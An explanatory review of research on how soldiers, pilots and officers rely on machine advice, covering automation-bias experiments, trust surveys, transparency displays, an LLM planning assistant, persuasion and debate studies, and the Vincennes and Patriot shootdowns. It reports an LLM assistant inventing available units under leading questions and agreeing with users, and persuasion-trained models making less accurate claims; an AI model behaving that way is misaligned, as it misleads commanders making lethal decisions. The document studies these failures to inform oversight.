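The labels may have had no effect, or 81 people may have been too few to reveal one. In the higher-resolution clips with a rifle or a camera, participants made the right decision about 61 per cent of the time, averaged over the conditions. If equal numbers of clips had true, false and no labels, the published coefficients and standard errors are consistent with true labels leading to right decisions up to 12 percentage points more often than false ones, or up to 8 points less often.

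The experiment therefore rules out rubber-stamping. If participants had mostly done what the labels suggested, false labels would have caused far more errors than true ones. But the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect that would still matter to a commander, such as automation bias at the level found in the West Point cadets, who followed about 8 per cent of wrong advice. To halve the range, the researchers would have needed about four times as many participants, or more than 300.

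The clips with a phone or a gun are even less informative. Participants were right in more than 90 per cent of them, so even perfect labels could hardly have improved their accuracy.

Dobos and colleagues think participants relied on what they could see for themselves, but also mention having warned all of them that the labels could be wrong. That warning probably mattered, since cadets in the American experiment switched about half as often when they read that the adviser was still in testing.

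However, participants judging by eye often shot at a stranger who was holding a camera. The coefficients imply that in the higher-resolution footage they made the right decision about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only 29 per cent of the time when it was a camera. They shot at the person with the camera even more often in blurrier footage. A correct label could have prevented many of these errors, and a trainee who disregarded one was showing algorithm aversion that could have killed a civilian.

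The analysis may have missed some benefit of the labels because it estimates one average effect across rifle and camera clips, and there was little room for improvement in the rifle clips. A separate analysis of the camera clips could show whether true labels reduced shooting in them.

One result came close to significance. Participants seemed to do worse without labels in the blurrier footage with a rifle or camera. This would make sense if people use an aid more when they can't see well. But the researchers estimated eight label effects, and chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about half the time.

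### What senior officers say they trust

Surveys can reach senior officers, who rarely take part in experiments. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey that asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges how much they trusted various imaginary AI systems. The services choose their generals and admirals from such officers. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier article on the same survey, reports that nearly 100 people gave more than 800 ratings, and describes them as a convenience sample that doesn't represent the US military as a whole.

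The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which a computer combines features at random so that researchers can estimate the average effect of each one. Every officer read about a large war against an equal opponent and rated nine systems from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The systems varied in nine ways:

- the platform, which could be on the ground, in the air or in space
- the purpose
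- the precision
- the degree of autonomy
- the number of civilians killed
- the number of friendly soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission
- the regulation
- which other country used the system

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which one step of the original scale equals 0.25. The table gives the main effects.

| Change in the system | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
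| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Neither the platform nor the other country clearly affected trust, even when that country was China or Russia. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the system carried out strikes. One officer wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from any strike system with no human to hold accountable.

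Officers' average trust ratings were mildly positive, although Lushenko stresses that they were sceptical. For most features, trust averaged between about 0.6 and 0.7, where 0.5 is neutral. It fell below neutral, to 0.47, only for systems that killed the most civilians.

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on the officers' ratings, but the officers had read how many people the system killed. A commander who receives a proposal has at most an estimate of the deaths it will cause, often from the same aid that made the proposal. Precision and the degree of human control are more useful guides, because testing and design documents can reveal them before anyone acts.

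The 2026 article presents the results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions. However, the scenario describes a new technology that Army forces use in a war, and the 2024 article discusses the same survey in terms of the battlefield. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar considerations at every level. They may, but the survey had no questions about an AI that recommends a campaign plan, and an officer who trusts a precise surveillance drone could still distrust such an AI.

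In support of that argument, Lushenko cites a survey of senior British officers by Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, and says it shows that British officers judge AI by much the same factors. But the survey is weak evidence about planning aids because it is about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to raise a person's physical or mental performance above normal. Miron and colleagues examine ethical principles such as necessity, dignity, informed consent and privacy. Informed consent, for example, matters a great deal to a soldier who takes a drug to stay awake but has little to do with whether a staff should believe an AI's estimate of enemy strength.

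### Stated trust and actual reliance

The West Point study suggests that asking officers how much they trust an aid is a poor way to find out whether they will use it well. Its trust index averaged 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public, yet cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. In the regression, people's attitudes to AI didn't significantly predict whether they would follow wrong advice.

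The answers to individual questions were more revealing than the index. Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers. When Kahn and colleagues asked whether AI was on balance more accurate than humans, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points among the public, while disagreement exceeded agreement by 7 points among cadets. Two groups can have the same score on an index that averages excitement, fear and beliefs about accuracy, even if they would treat a doubtful recommendation very differently.

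Stated trust may still predict how often people accept advice overall. In the nine-country study, people with more trust in AI were more likely to switch their answers after receiving its advice. But this result combines right and wrong advice, so it isn't evidence of calibrated reliance.

Surveys can also give a misleading picture of a whole generation. In November 2023, Lushenko put the same questions to nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly if these contributed a lot to the mission. The West Point cadets mostly didn't follow wrong advice, although that survey alone might have suggested that cadets would do so readily. The two studies involved different groups and asked different questions.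 Survey respondents can accept an inaccurate system without consequence, whereas a cadet who looks at the wing of an aircraft can see that the AI is wrong.

### Why the results differ

The experiments and surveys measured different things, so several of their conclusions can be true at once.

| Study | Decision | Comparison | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Is the aircraft friendly? | Cadets and the public | How often did people reject right advice? |
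| *Black Box Warfare* | Should the strike go ahead? | Human and AI sources | Were the approved strikes justified? |
| Dobos and colleagues | Should the gunner shoot? | True, false and no labels | Was there a moderate effect? |
| Lushenko | How much do you trust this system? | Features of the system | Would the officer act on its advice? |

Only the aircraft and video experiments used tasks with right answers, which are needed to distinguish an operator who rejects bad advice from one who rejects advice in general. The Israeli study shows that acceptance depends on the source, but without right answers it can't measure acceptance of good and bad advice separately. Lushenko's survey doesn't measure acceptance.

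People in these studies also had different evidence of their own. Members of the public could barely tell the aircraft apart and switched most, while cadets were better at the task and switched less. The Australians had continuous video and apparently paid little attention to the labels. The Israeli personnel had to rely on intelligence from others, and they were sensitive to its source and level of detail. These results are consistent with people relying on a machine when they lack confidence in what they can see for themselves, and becoming more cautious when a mistake could kill civilians. The studies differ in many other ways, so this interpretation needs a direct test. The results from the camera clips suggest that confidence matters more than accuracy, since the trainees kept trusting their eyes even when their eyes misled them.

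If this is correct, it is a problem for a staff that reviews a finished plan without drafting one itself. An officer who first sees the situation in the aid's summary is much like a civilian who can't tell one wing from another.

### From an aircraft to a plan

Judging a course of action is more complicated than the tasks in these experiments. Identifying an aircraft takes one judgement, which the viewer can check against a picture. Approving a strike is harder, but it is still a yes-or-no decision about one target. A course of action contains dozens of claims about time, supplies, terrain and the enemy, some of which can't be checked before the operation begins. The operator can also change the plan, an option that none of these experiments gave participants. Only a few experiments have tested advice in the form of a plan.

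In the aircraft experiment, everyone also had to commit to an answer before hearing from the AI, which probably made them less likely to follow it blindly. A planning aid is attractive because the staff doesn't have to produce its own answer first. A commander could get some of the same protection with little extra work by having one officer sketch a plan, or at least write down where the main effort should go, before anyone opens the aid's proposal.

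The experimental AI was also wrong half the time, which is far worse than any aid an army would knowingly field. This probably makes the results too optimistic. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen an aid produce forty sound plans in a row may check the next one less carefully than a cadet checks an aircraft.

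Participants worked alone, whereas staff officers answer to superiors. Kahn and colleagues point out that a unit could, through its procedures, instruct people to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. An officer might then spot a bad plan and pass it on anyway, so a test of individual judgement would not predict the outcome.

The aircraft experiment also didn't measure omissions, the other half of automation bias, which may be the more dangerous half in planning. If a plan has no reserve or no route for withdrawal, the operator has to notice what is missing, because the plan contains no false statement to catch. To measure this, a unit could delete a necessary task from a sound plan, give the plan to its officers and count how many ask about the missing task.

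## Experiments on recommended plans and explanations

In the aircraft experiments, people committed to an answer before they got the machine's advice, but a planning aid usually shows its plan first. More than thirty years ago, researchers used airline pilots to test how seeing the plan first affects expert planners.

### A route on the screen first

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 commercial pilots four problems in which the weather might force them off their planned route. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten of them used each version of a planning program:

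- **Sketching.** The pilot drew a route by clicking on waypoints, and the computer worked out fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes.
- **On request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic.** The computer also proposed a route at the start, one that the forecast showed as free of turbulence and rain.

Every pilot could see the same weather data and could sketch routes by hand.

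The third problem was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, which the researchers deliberately chose because the program handled it badly. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily have grown and merged. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose that route, compared with three of the ten with the on-request version and one of the ten sketchers.

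These groups are small, and Layton and colleagues give no significance test for the comparison. If the versions made no difference, a gap as wide as four against one would occur by chance about 30 per cent of the time. The first problem gives firmer evidence. A line of storms lay across a flight from Portland towards Chicago, and the computer's route passed close to its northern edge. In each group that could get a suggestion, nine of the ten pilots took that route. Two of the sketchers took it, while six stayed further north. All of these routes were acceptable, but the computer's left less margin if the forecast was wrong.

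The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and their comments help explain the difference. To finish a route by hand, sketchers had to pick the next waypoint beside the storm, which made them look closely at that part of the map. They then noticed how near the storm was and began to wonder whether it might move. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country and thought it was fine. The designers hadn't foreseen this effect in that problem either.

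Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out detailed routes on both sides of the weather, compared with only five of those who sketched routes, so it would be too simple to call the pilots who took the poor route to San Antonio complacent. Several of the nine drew a western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for the last third of it, and dropped it for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's route without asking what might be wrong with it. One later said he preferred the western route.

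These pilots had come to treat the computer's plan as the default, so a single fault in the alternative was enough for them to reject it. A staff officer who finds a fault in the alternative to an aid's plan should therefore look just as hard for faults in the aid's plan before rejecting the alternative.

Sketching had drawbacks too. In the second problem, four of the ten sketchers went south of a storm into headwinds, using about 3 per cent more fuel and arriving about eight minutes later than they would have by going north. Three sketchers never opened the wind display. Nineteen of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion went north. On the way to San Antonio, one sketcher flew around the entire storm and used 24 per cent more fuel than the sensible western route needed. The sketcher who chose the poor eastern route did so by picking one waypoint at a time, without comparing whole routes.

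The computer was better at searching many routes, and sketching their own route made pilots more likely to doubt the forecast. None of the three versions made pilots sketch a route before they saw the computer's, so the experiment can't show how well that order would work.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, studied 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. They concluded that an early suggestion can influence both how people assess the situation and how they compare the options. This weakens the usual safeguard of leaving the final decision to a person, because the suggestion may already have shaped the knowledge they would use to reject it.

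### Showing the reasons and the doubts

Another approach leaves the machine's plan on the screen and shows more information about it. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory set out three levels of such "transparency". The first shows the machine's proposal and its goal. The second adds the reasons for the proposal, including constraints and trade-offs. The third adds the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in both. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, examined five studies of these ideas.

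The clearest results come from *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice. Plan A was the wrong choice in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, which participants received in messages before each mission.

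Everyone played eight missions at each level. At the lowest level, they saw only the plans. The middle level added the factors behind the recommendation, such as speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities, in a text box and in a wheel whose wedges showed how much each factor counted. The highest level faded some wedges to mark uncertainty and added notes, for example that nobody knew how fog would affect speed. It didn't add a forecast of each plan's outcome.

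The table uses the rates that Bhaskara reports. The last column combines them, given that the agent was right five times in eight.

| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who followed the agent every time would have been right in 62.5 per cent of missions. When participants saw only the plans, they did slightly better. When they also saw the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, they did much better, with no increase in workload or response time.

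Showing the reasoning helped participants judge both right and wrong advice. Marking the uncertainty hardly changed how often they accepted right advice, but they rejected wrong advice 14 percentage points more often. If the marking had only made them more suspicious, they would also have rejected more of the right advice.

A unit's gain from the fullest display depends on how good its aid is. If Mercado's rates held for a planning aid whose proposals were valid 70 per cent of the time, operators would let through 57 bad plans per 1,000 proposals instead of 135, and reject 77 good ones instead of 168. If 97 per cent of proposals were valid, they would let through about 6 bad plans instead of 14, and reject 107 good ones instead of 233. With a very good aid, most of the benefit comes from rejecting fewer good plans.

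Operators will probably do worse with real aids than those rates suggest. The information in Mercado's explanations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, whereas a language model's stated reasons may not match what produced its plan. Participants had also received the information they needed to see that plan A was wrong, and a list of the factors the agent had weighed made it easier to notice one it had left out. If a bridge has collapsed but the aid has no record of it and the staff haven't heard, an explanation of the route won't reveal the collapse.

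Other studies in Bhaskara's review found less benefit from added detail. In one by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while answering messages and watching for threats, and an agent sometimes advised a change of route. One group saw only the advice. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and accepted wrong advice significantly less often. A third group saw the reason and how old that information was, but did not show this improvement.

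That result complicates the case for having aids display the age of their data. Wright and colleagues thought the extra line created ambiguity. An hour-old report of fog may still be true or may be useless, and operators couldn't tell which from the display. The age might have been more useful if shown with a possible response, such as sending a drone to check the road and how long that would take, though the study didn't test this.

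In another of the studies, the agent told participants that it didn't know how long a search would take and was assuming they would find the missing man quickly. People accepted right advice most often when the display included this statement, but they gave that display the lowest ratings for usability. The researchers didn't report whether either difference was statistically significant. If both are real, a headquarters that lets its officers choose the display they like best could end up with one that makes them less likely to accept right advice.

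A third study measured how well people understood a robot's situation. They understood it best when they could see the robot's reasons and the outcomes it predicted, and also showing its uncertainty didn't help further. Bhaskara concluded that the research so far didn't settle how much an operator should see. Showing uncertainty seems most promising when it applies to a definite choice and the operator has another plan to fall back on, as in Mercado's experiment.

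### When an explanation helps someone catch an error

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations from an AI help people make more accurate decisions. Participants did tasks such as judging the sentiment of product reviews and answering law-school admission questions, with advice from AI systems that were about as accurate as the participants. The advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

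This result probably differs from Mercado's because of what people could do with the explanation. An operator who reads that the agent chose a vehicle for its speed can compare that reason with an order to stay hidden. A reader who sees which words made a review look positive gets an argument for the answer but no separate fact to test it against.

An explanation can also fail because it tells people what they can already see. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes an aid that helped people pick out a hostile ship from its movements. Participants were no more accurate when the aid also showed its reasoning, although their response times suggested that they had taken it in. When they picked the right ship, they identified its hostile behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time, so there was little left to explain. They may also have had little attention to spare because they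 were keeping track of past moves.

Explanations therefore seem most useful for claims that the operator doesn't already know but can check, such as the assumed speed of a convoy. Operators usually can't check claims about the enemy commander's intentions, so explaining them will mostly make the plan sound better. More detail about the target also made Israeli personnel more willing to act on an AI's advice, which is an improvement only if the advice was good.

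Operators may benefit more from learning about the task than from an explanation of the individual recommendation. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), people who saw the context of the task were less inclined to over-rely on the system than people who saw explanations, and were better at identifying the conditions in which it went wrong. Both kinds of information raised mental demand equally. In the Air Force sprint where a tool proposed an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, a note that the tool ignored cloud would probably have helped more than several sentences on why the weapon suited the target.

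However, people can know that an aid is unreliable and still check its work poorly. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) had people check the work of simulated aids that assigned delivery trucks with between 40 and 100 per cent accuracy. Participants trusted the less accurate aids less, as they should have, but still did significantly worse at checking any aid that made mistakes than with the flawless one. The task itself probably explains some of that drop, because someone who approves everything will score perfectly with a flawless aid. Frame and colleagues suggest another cause, anchoring, in which people start from the aid's answer and don't move far enough away from it. A pilot who goes back to the computer's route after rejecting one alternative is doing something similar.

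Participants who reported more experience with path planning and AI algorithms were less accurate at checking. The experiment didn't control who had that experience, so it may not be the cause of the lower accuracy. Still, a headquarters shouldn't assume that its most experienced AI user is its best reviewer.

The same participants understood a short written explanation better than a flowchart or annotated tables, and they also trusted it most. Before choosing it for those reasons, a headquarters would still need to test whether officers who read it find more of the errors.

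### When an aid helps and when it distracts

A suitable decision aid can improve planning and make it easier. In *Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* (2024), participants planned intelligence-gathering routes in scenarios of varying difficulty. In the first of two experiments, they judged pairs of routes for two trucks. Using the aid was associated with using simpler rules of thumb, and participants who used simpler rules chose better routes. In the second experiment, participants saw one route at a time and picked the best two in turn. The aid directly improved their decisions and reduced their reported workload.

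Computers are well suited to comparing routes because much of the problem comes down to distances, deadlines and priorities. A person who stops weighing every trade-off may lose little when the aid has weighed them properly. But in Layton's thunderstorm problem, the computer's calculation left out the important uncertainty, and the pilots had to account for it themselves.

Language models can advise on much less structured problems, but reading their advice takes attention. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of the simulation company CAE responded to intruders, accidents and false alarms at a simulated sensitive site. They had a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Each ten-minute run contained either five threats, one after another,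 or fourteen that could overlap.

In half the runs, participants had an assistant made of three language models. One wrote a plan for the whole scenario at the start, another suggested the next step as events unfolded, and the third answered questions. The researchers thought most of its suggestions were credible. The results were still no better with it, and in one respect they were worse:

| | Threats investigated | Threats resolved |
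|---|---|---|
| 5 threats, no assistant | 100% | 80% |
| 5 threats, with assistant | 96% | 76% |
| 14 threats, no assistant | 84% | 42% |
| 14 threats, with assistant | 67% | 41% |

Only the fall from 84 to 67 per cent was statistically significant. It means participants left about two more threats uninvestigated in a busy run when they had the assistant.

Eye tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant and correspondingly less watching the site, which may explain this result. They seldom used the assistant for discussion, asking it roughly one detailed question per run. They spent most of their time on it reading text that kept changing.

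The number of threats resolved didn't fall, so with the assistant, participants in busy runs resolved about 62 per cent of the threats they investigated, compared with 50 per cent without it. The assistant may have helped them resolve threats they had begun investigating, or they may not have had time to resolve the threats they overlooked anyway. In a real defence, operators would still benefit from knowing about threats they couldn't resolve.

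The assistant also invented facts in response to leading questions. It told one participant that more armed units were available, although its instructions listed only one. An officer who asks "Do we have a reserve?" needs to see the unit's name and location, because a "yes" alone may only reflect the assistant's tendency to agree.

Price and colleagues studied novices with no military experience, and the task may have been too simple to need much advice. The assistant used early models (OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and GPT-4o) and didn't know where the units were. Better models and a clearer display would remove some of these problems. The time spent reading would be harder to remove, and it matters most when a decision is due within minutes. Consistent with this, participants' trust in the assistant fell from 70 to 52.5 out of 100 when the runs became busy. Price and colleagues suggest that future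 studies use experienced participants and more realistic scenarios.

### Arguing for one plan or for both

A language model that has proposed a plan can keep arguing for it as long as the officer listens. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how persuasive 19 models were on 707 political issues, in three experiments with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructing it in how to persuade made it as much as 27 per cent more persuasive. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence worked particularly well.

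The researchers also found that where training or instructions made a model more persuasive, its factual claims became less accurate. A long list of supporting facts is therefore poor evidence that a recommendation is sound, especially if nobody has time to check them.

Staff officers may be harder to persuade about a military plan than members of the public were about politics, because officers can check a model's claims against reconnaissance reports. But developers could still make a planning aid more persuasive without intending to. Training it to produce the plans that officers most often accept would reward persuasive writing as well as good planning. Rewarding plans that held up in war games against an independent enemy team would carry less of this risk.

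One possible remedy is to have a second adviser argue the other side. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges answered questions about a long text they couldn't read in full. In one format, a single expert who had read it argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. In the other, two experts argued for opposing answers. The judges were right 74 per cent of the time with one expert and 84 per cent with two. The debates were also about a third shorter.

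The experts in that comparison were people. When an expert argued alone, about half of the judges' errors happened because the expert had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate has an incentive to point out. Michael and colleagues also tried AI debaters, which were less skilled, and found signs that greater skill makes debate work better but makes a lone expert more misleading. This is a reason to worry more about one-sided advice as models improve.

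*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) supports this in experiments where the debaters were language models. Human judges answered 88 per cent of questions correctly after reading debates, compared with 60 per cent without any arguments. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges find the right answer. In the political experiments, greater persuasiveness came with less accurate claims, but the models had no opponent to point out the inaccuracies.

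A staff could use the same method by having one model argue for the recommended course of action and another for the runner-up, and requiring both to cite reports that the operator can open. The benefit would probably be smaller than in these experiments, because the debaters there had a text that contained the answer, and no document shows how a battle will go. Also, if both models relied on the same wrong enemy position, neither would challenge it. Debate seems best suited to bringing out evidence that one side would omit, such as a supply report that rules out the recommended route.

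### Making people think before they accept

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think harder about an AI's advice. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. A tired staff told to draft its own plan first may well do it carelessly, so a commander would have to insist that it be done properly.

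Deciding first takes a lot of work if it means producing a whole plan. A quick sketch may be enough, since the participants who sketched in Layton's experiment seem to have benefited from looking closely at one part of the map. But none of these experiments compared a sketch with a full plan, so a headquarters would have to find out for itself how little drafting is enough.

Using the machine as a critic would also leave the drafting to people. The sketching version in Layton's experiment partly did this. The pilot proposed each route and the computer calculated the extra fuel and time, but it didn't warn pilots who forgot the wind. Layton and colleagues suggested alerts for important data that the planner might overlook. Such an alert could have helped the pilots who flew into headwinds, and the computer wouldn't have had to show them a finished route first.

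All these remedies assume that a person's review improves on the machine's plan. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested that assumption across 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall occurred mainly in decision-making tasks, and results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something. Whether the AI explained itself or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

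A person and an AI working together tended to beat either one alone when the person was better than the AI. When the AI was better, the pair tended to do worse than the AI alone, presumably because people overruled good advice too often. If a planning tool produces viable plans twice as often as a tired crew, as the best one did in the Air Force's third sprint, a reviewer from that crew could easily make the results worse.

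Mercado's participants worked with a weaker agent, whose recommendations were correct in 62.5 per cent of missions. At the highest level of transparency, the participants chose correctly in 86 per cent. They also had messages about the commander's intent and recent intelligence that the agent hadn't taken into account. An officer who sees only the aid's summary of the battlefield lacks that extra information, and is more likely to help by calling a forward unit to check one fact than by rereading the plan.

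## Evidence from military operations

Inquiries into military accidents show how operators treat a machine's output when a mistake could kill them or someone else. In three of the best-documented cases, a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the US Army shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) presents these as opposite failures, saying that the 1988 crew disregarded correct information from their system and the 2003 crews believed wrong classifications. The official inquiries support its description of 2003 much better than its description of 1988.

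These systems tracked aircraft and missiles and didn't propose whole courses of action, but their crews still had at most a few minutes to decide whether to act on what was on the screen.

### An airliner that seemed to be diving

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar and combined the tracks with other data. Its operators first labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy".

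They soon changed the label to F-14, an Iranian fighter, because they misread a transponder signal. A transponder answers a radio query with a code. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the airliner replied only on a channel that all aircraft can use. But the sailor identifying aircraft had a separate device that listened for replies from one area at a time, and he left it pointing at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The device probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The code it received matched one that the crew associated with F-14s, so he announced a possible F-14.

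The crew had two chances to correct this. A sailor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's delay. An officer also called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Captain Rogers, the ship's commander, raised a hand to acknowledge him and went on with the battle.

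Operators then began to report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The ship's data recordings show that it climbed the whole time.

| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | What operators recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nautical miles | 9,000–10,000 ft, climbing | One remembered it starting to descend by this point. |
| 15 nautical miles | about 11,000 ft, climbing | One remembered 11,000 ft and another 7,700 ft. |
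| 10 nautical miles, as the first missile left | 12,950 ft, climbing | One remembered 7,800 ft and another 10,000 ft and falling. |

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats. His air-defence officer told him that the aircraft was diving and speeding up. The officer's console would have shown it climbing, but he relied on his team's shouted reports and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them." Two missiles hit the airliner and killed nearly 300 people.

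Navy doctors thought that stress had led the sailor who made most of the reports to distort the data to fit an attack he already expected. They called this "scenario fulfilment". The inquiry also suggested that he might have confused altitude with range. *The Vincennes incident*, a later analysis, explores a third possibility, that operators mixed up track numbers. The ship first reported the airliner as track 4474 and then as 4131, and 4474 later belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. An operator who entered 4474 after that would have read the other aircraft's altitude.

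Operators' memories are poor evidence of which explanation is right. The inquiry found that one operator's figure of 7,800 feet was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, while the wreckage was falling.

CSET writes that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise this. Kahn and colleagues repeat the claim and use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. The inquiry contradicts them. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type. Aegis was right about the altitude and the transponder channel, but it made no recommendation for the crew to reject. The crew believed an electronic signal that they had linked to the wrong aircraft, and then didn't look at a correct number on another display. The case is better evidence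 that a wrong first label can stop people from checking.

Senior officers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. General George Crist, his superior, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft was still flying straight at a ship in battle and ignoring warnings.

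The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat. He considered its path, the absence of radar emissions, what an F-14 could do to a ship and how earlier flights had behaved. His task was easier because the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship, but his reasons show that a crew could doubt the label in the time available.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as a radar-homing missile coming straight at them. The system queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

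The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight factors that contributed to a US Patriot battery shooting down the Tornado, which the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were based on types from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. They also hadn't loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

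The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. It found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official news story. Both findings can be true, because the crew did what their procedures required but those procedures suited a different war.

After that loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so batteries left their systems in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. On 2 April this precaution contributed to the shootdown of a US Navy F/A-18 (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). The system reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in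 automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, killing the pilot.

Hawley's account and US Central Command's summary differ on how the error began. According to the summary, which appears in a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile. In both accounts, headquarters accepted the false classification. Hawley's account also shows that an operator can lose control of a system without trusting it too much. The officer wanted more time to judge, but either didn't know or had forgotten what the order would do in that mode.

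Patriot rarely shot down friendly aircraft relative to the number of flights, but these errors made up a large share of its engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But US units made only 11 engagements, so 18 per cent were against friendly aircraft. To reduce that share to 1 per cent with the same nine missiles, the error rate per flight would have had to be about 22 times lower.

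To judge a missile warning, an operator therefore needed to know how often such warnings were correct when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The system's 99.99 per cent accuracy across all flights was the wrong figure for this purpose.

Trusting Patriot also had benefits. The crews engaged all nine enemy missiles and almost certainly destroyed every one, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Crews who doubted every warning would have endangered the troops they were protecting. The Board wanted more operator control, better identification and better links with other units, which would have given crews information to check a warning against. It didn't recommend that crews ignore the system.

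CSET traces the difference between the two services to their habits. The Army's written guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each contact and taught them that equipment could fail. These habits probably mattered, but three accidents are too few to separate their effect from that of differences in threat, crew and equipment.

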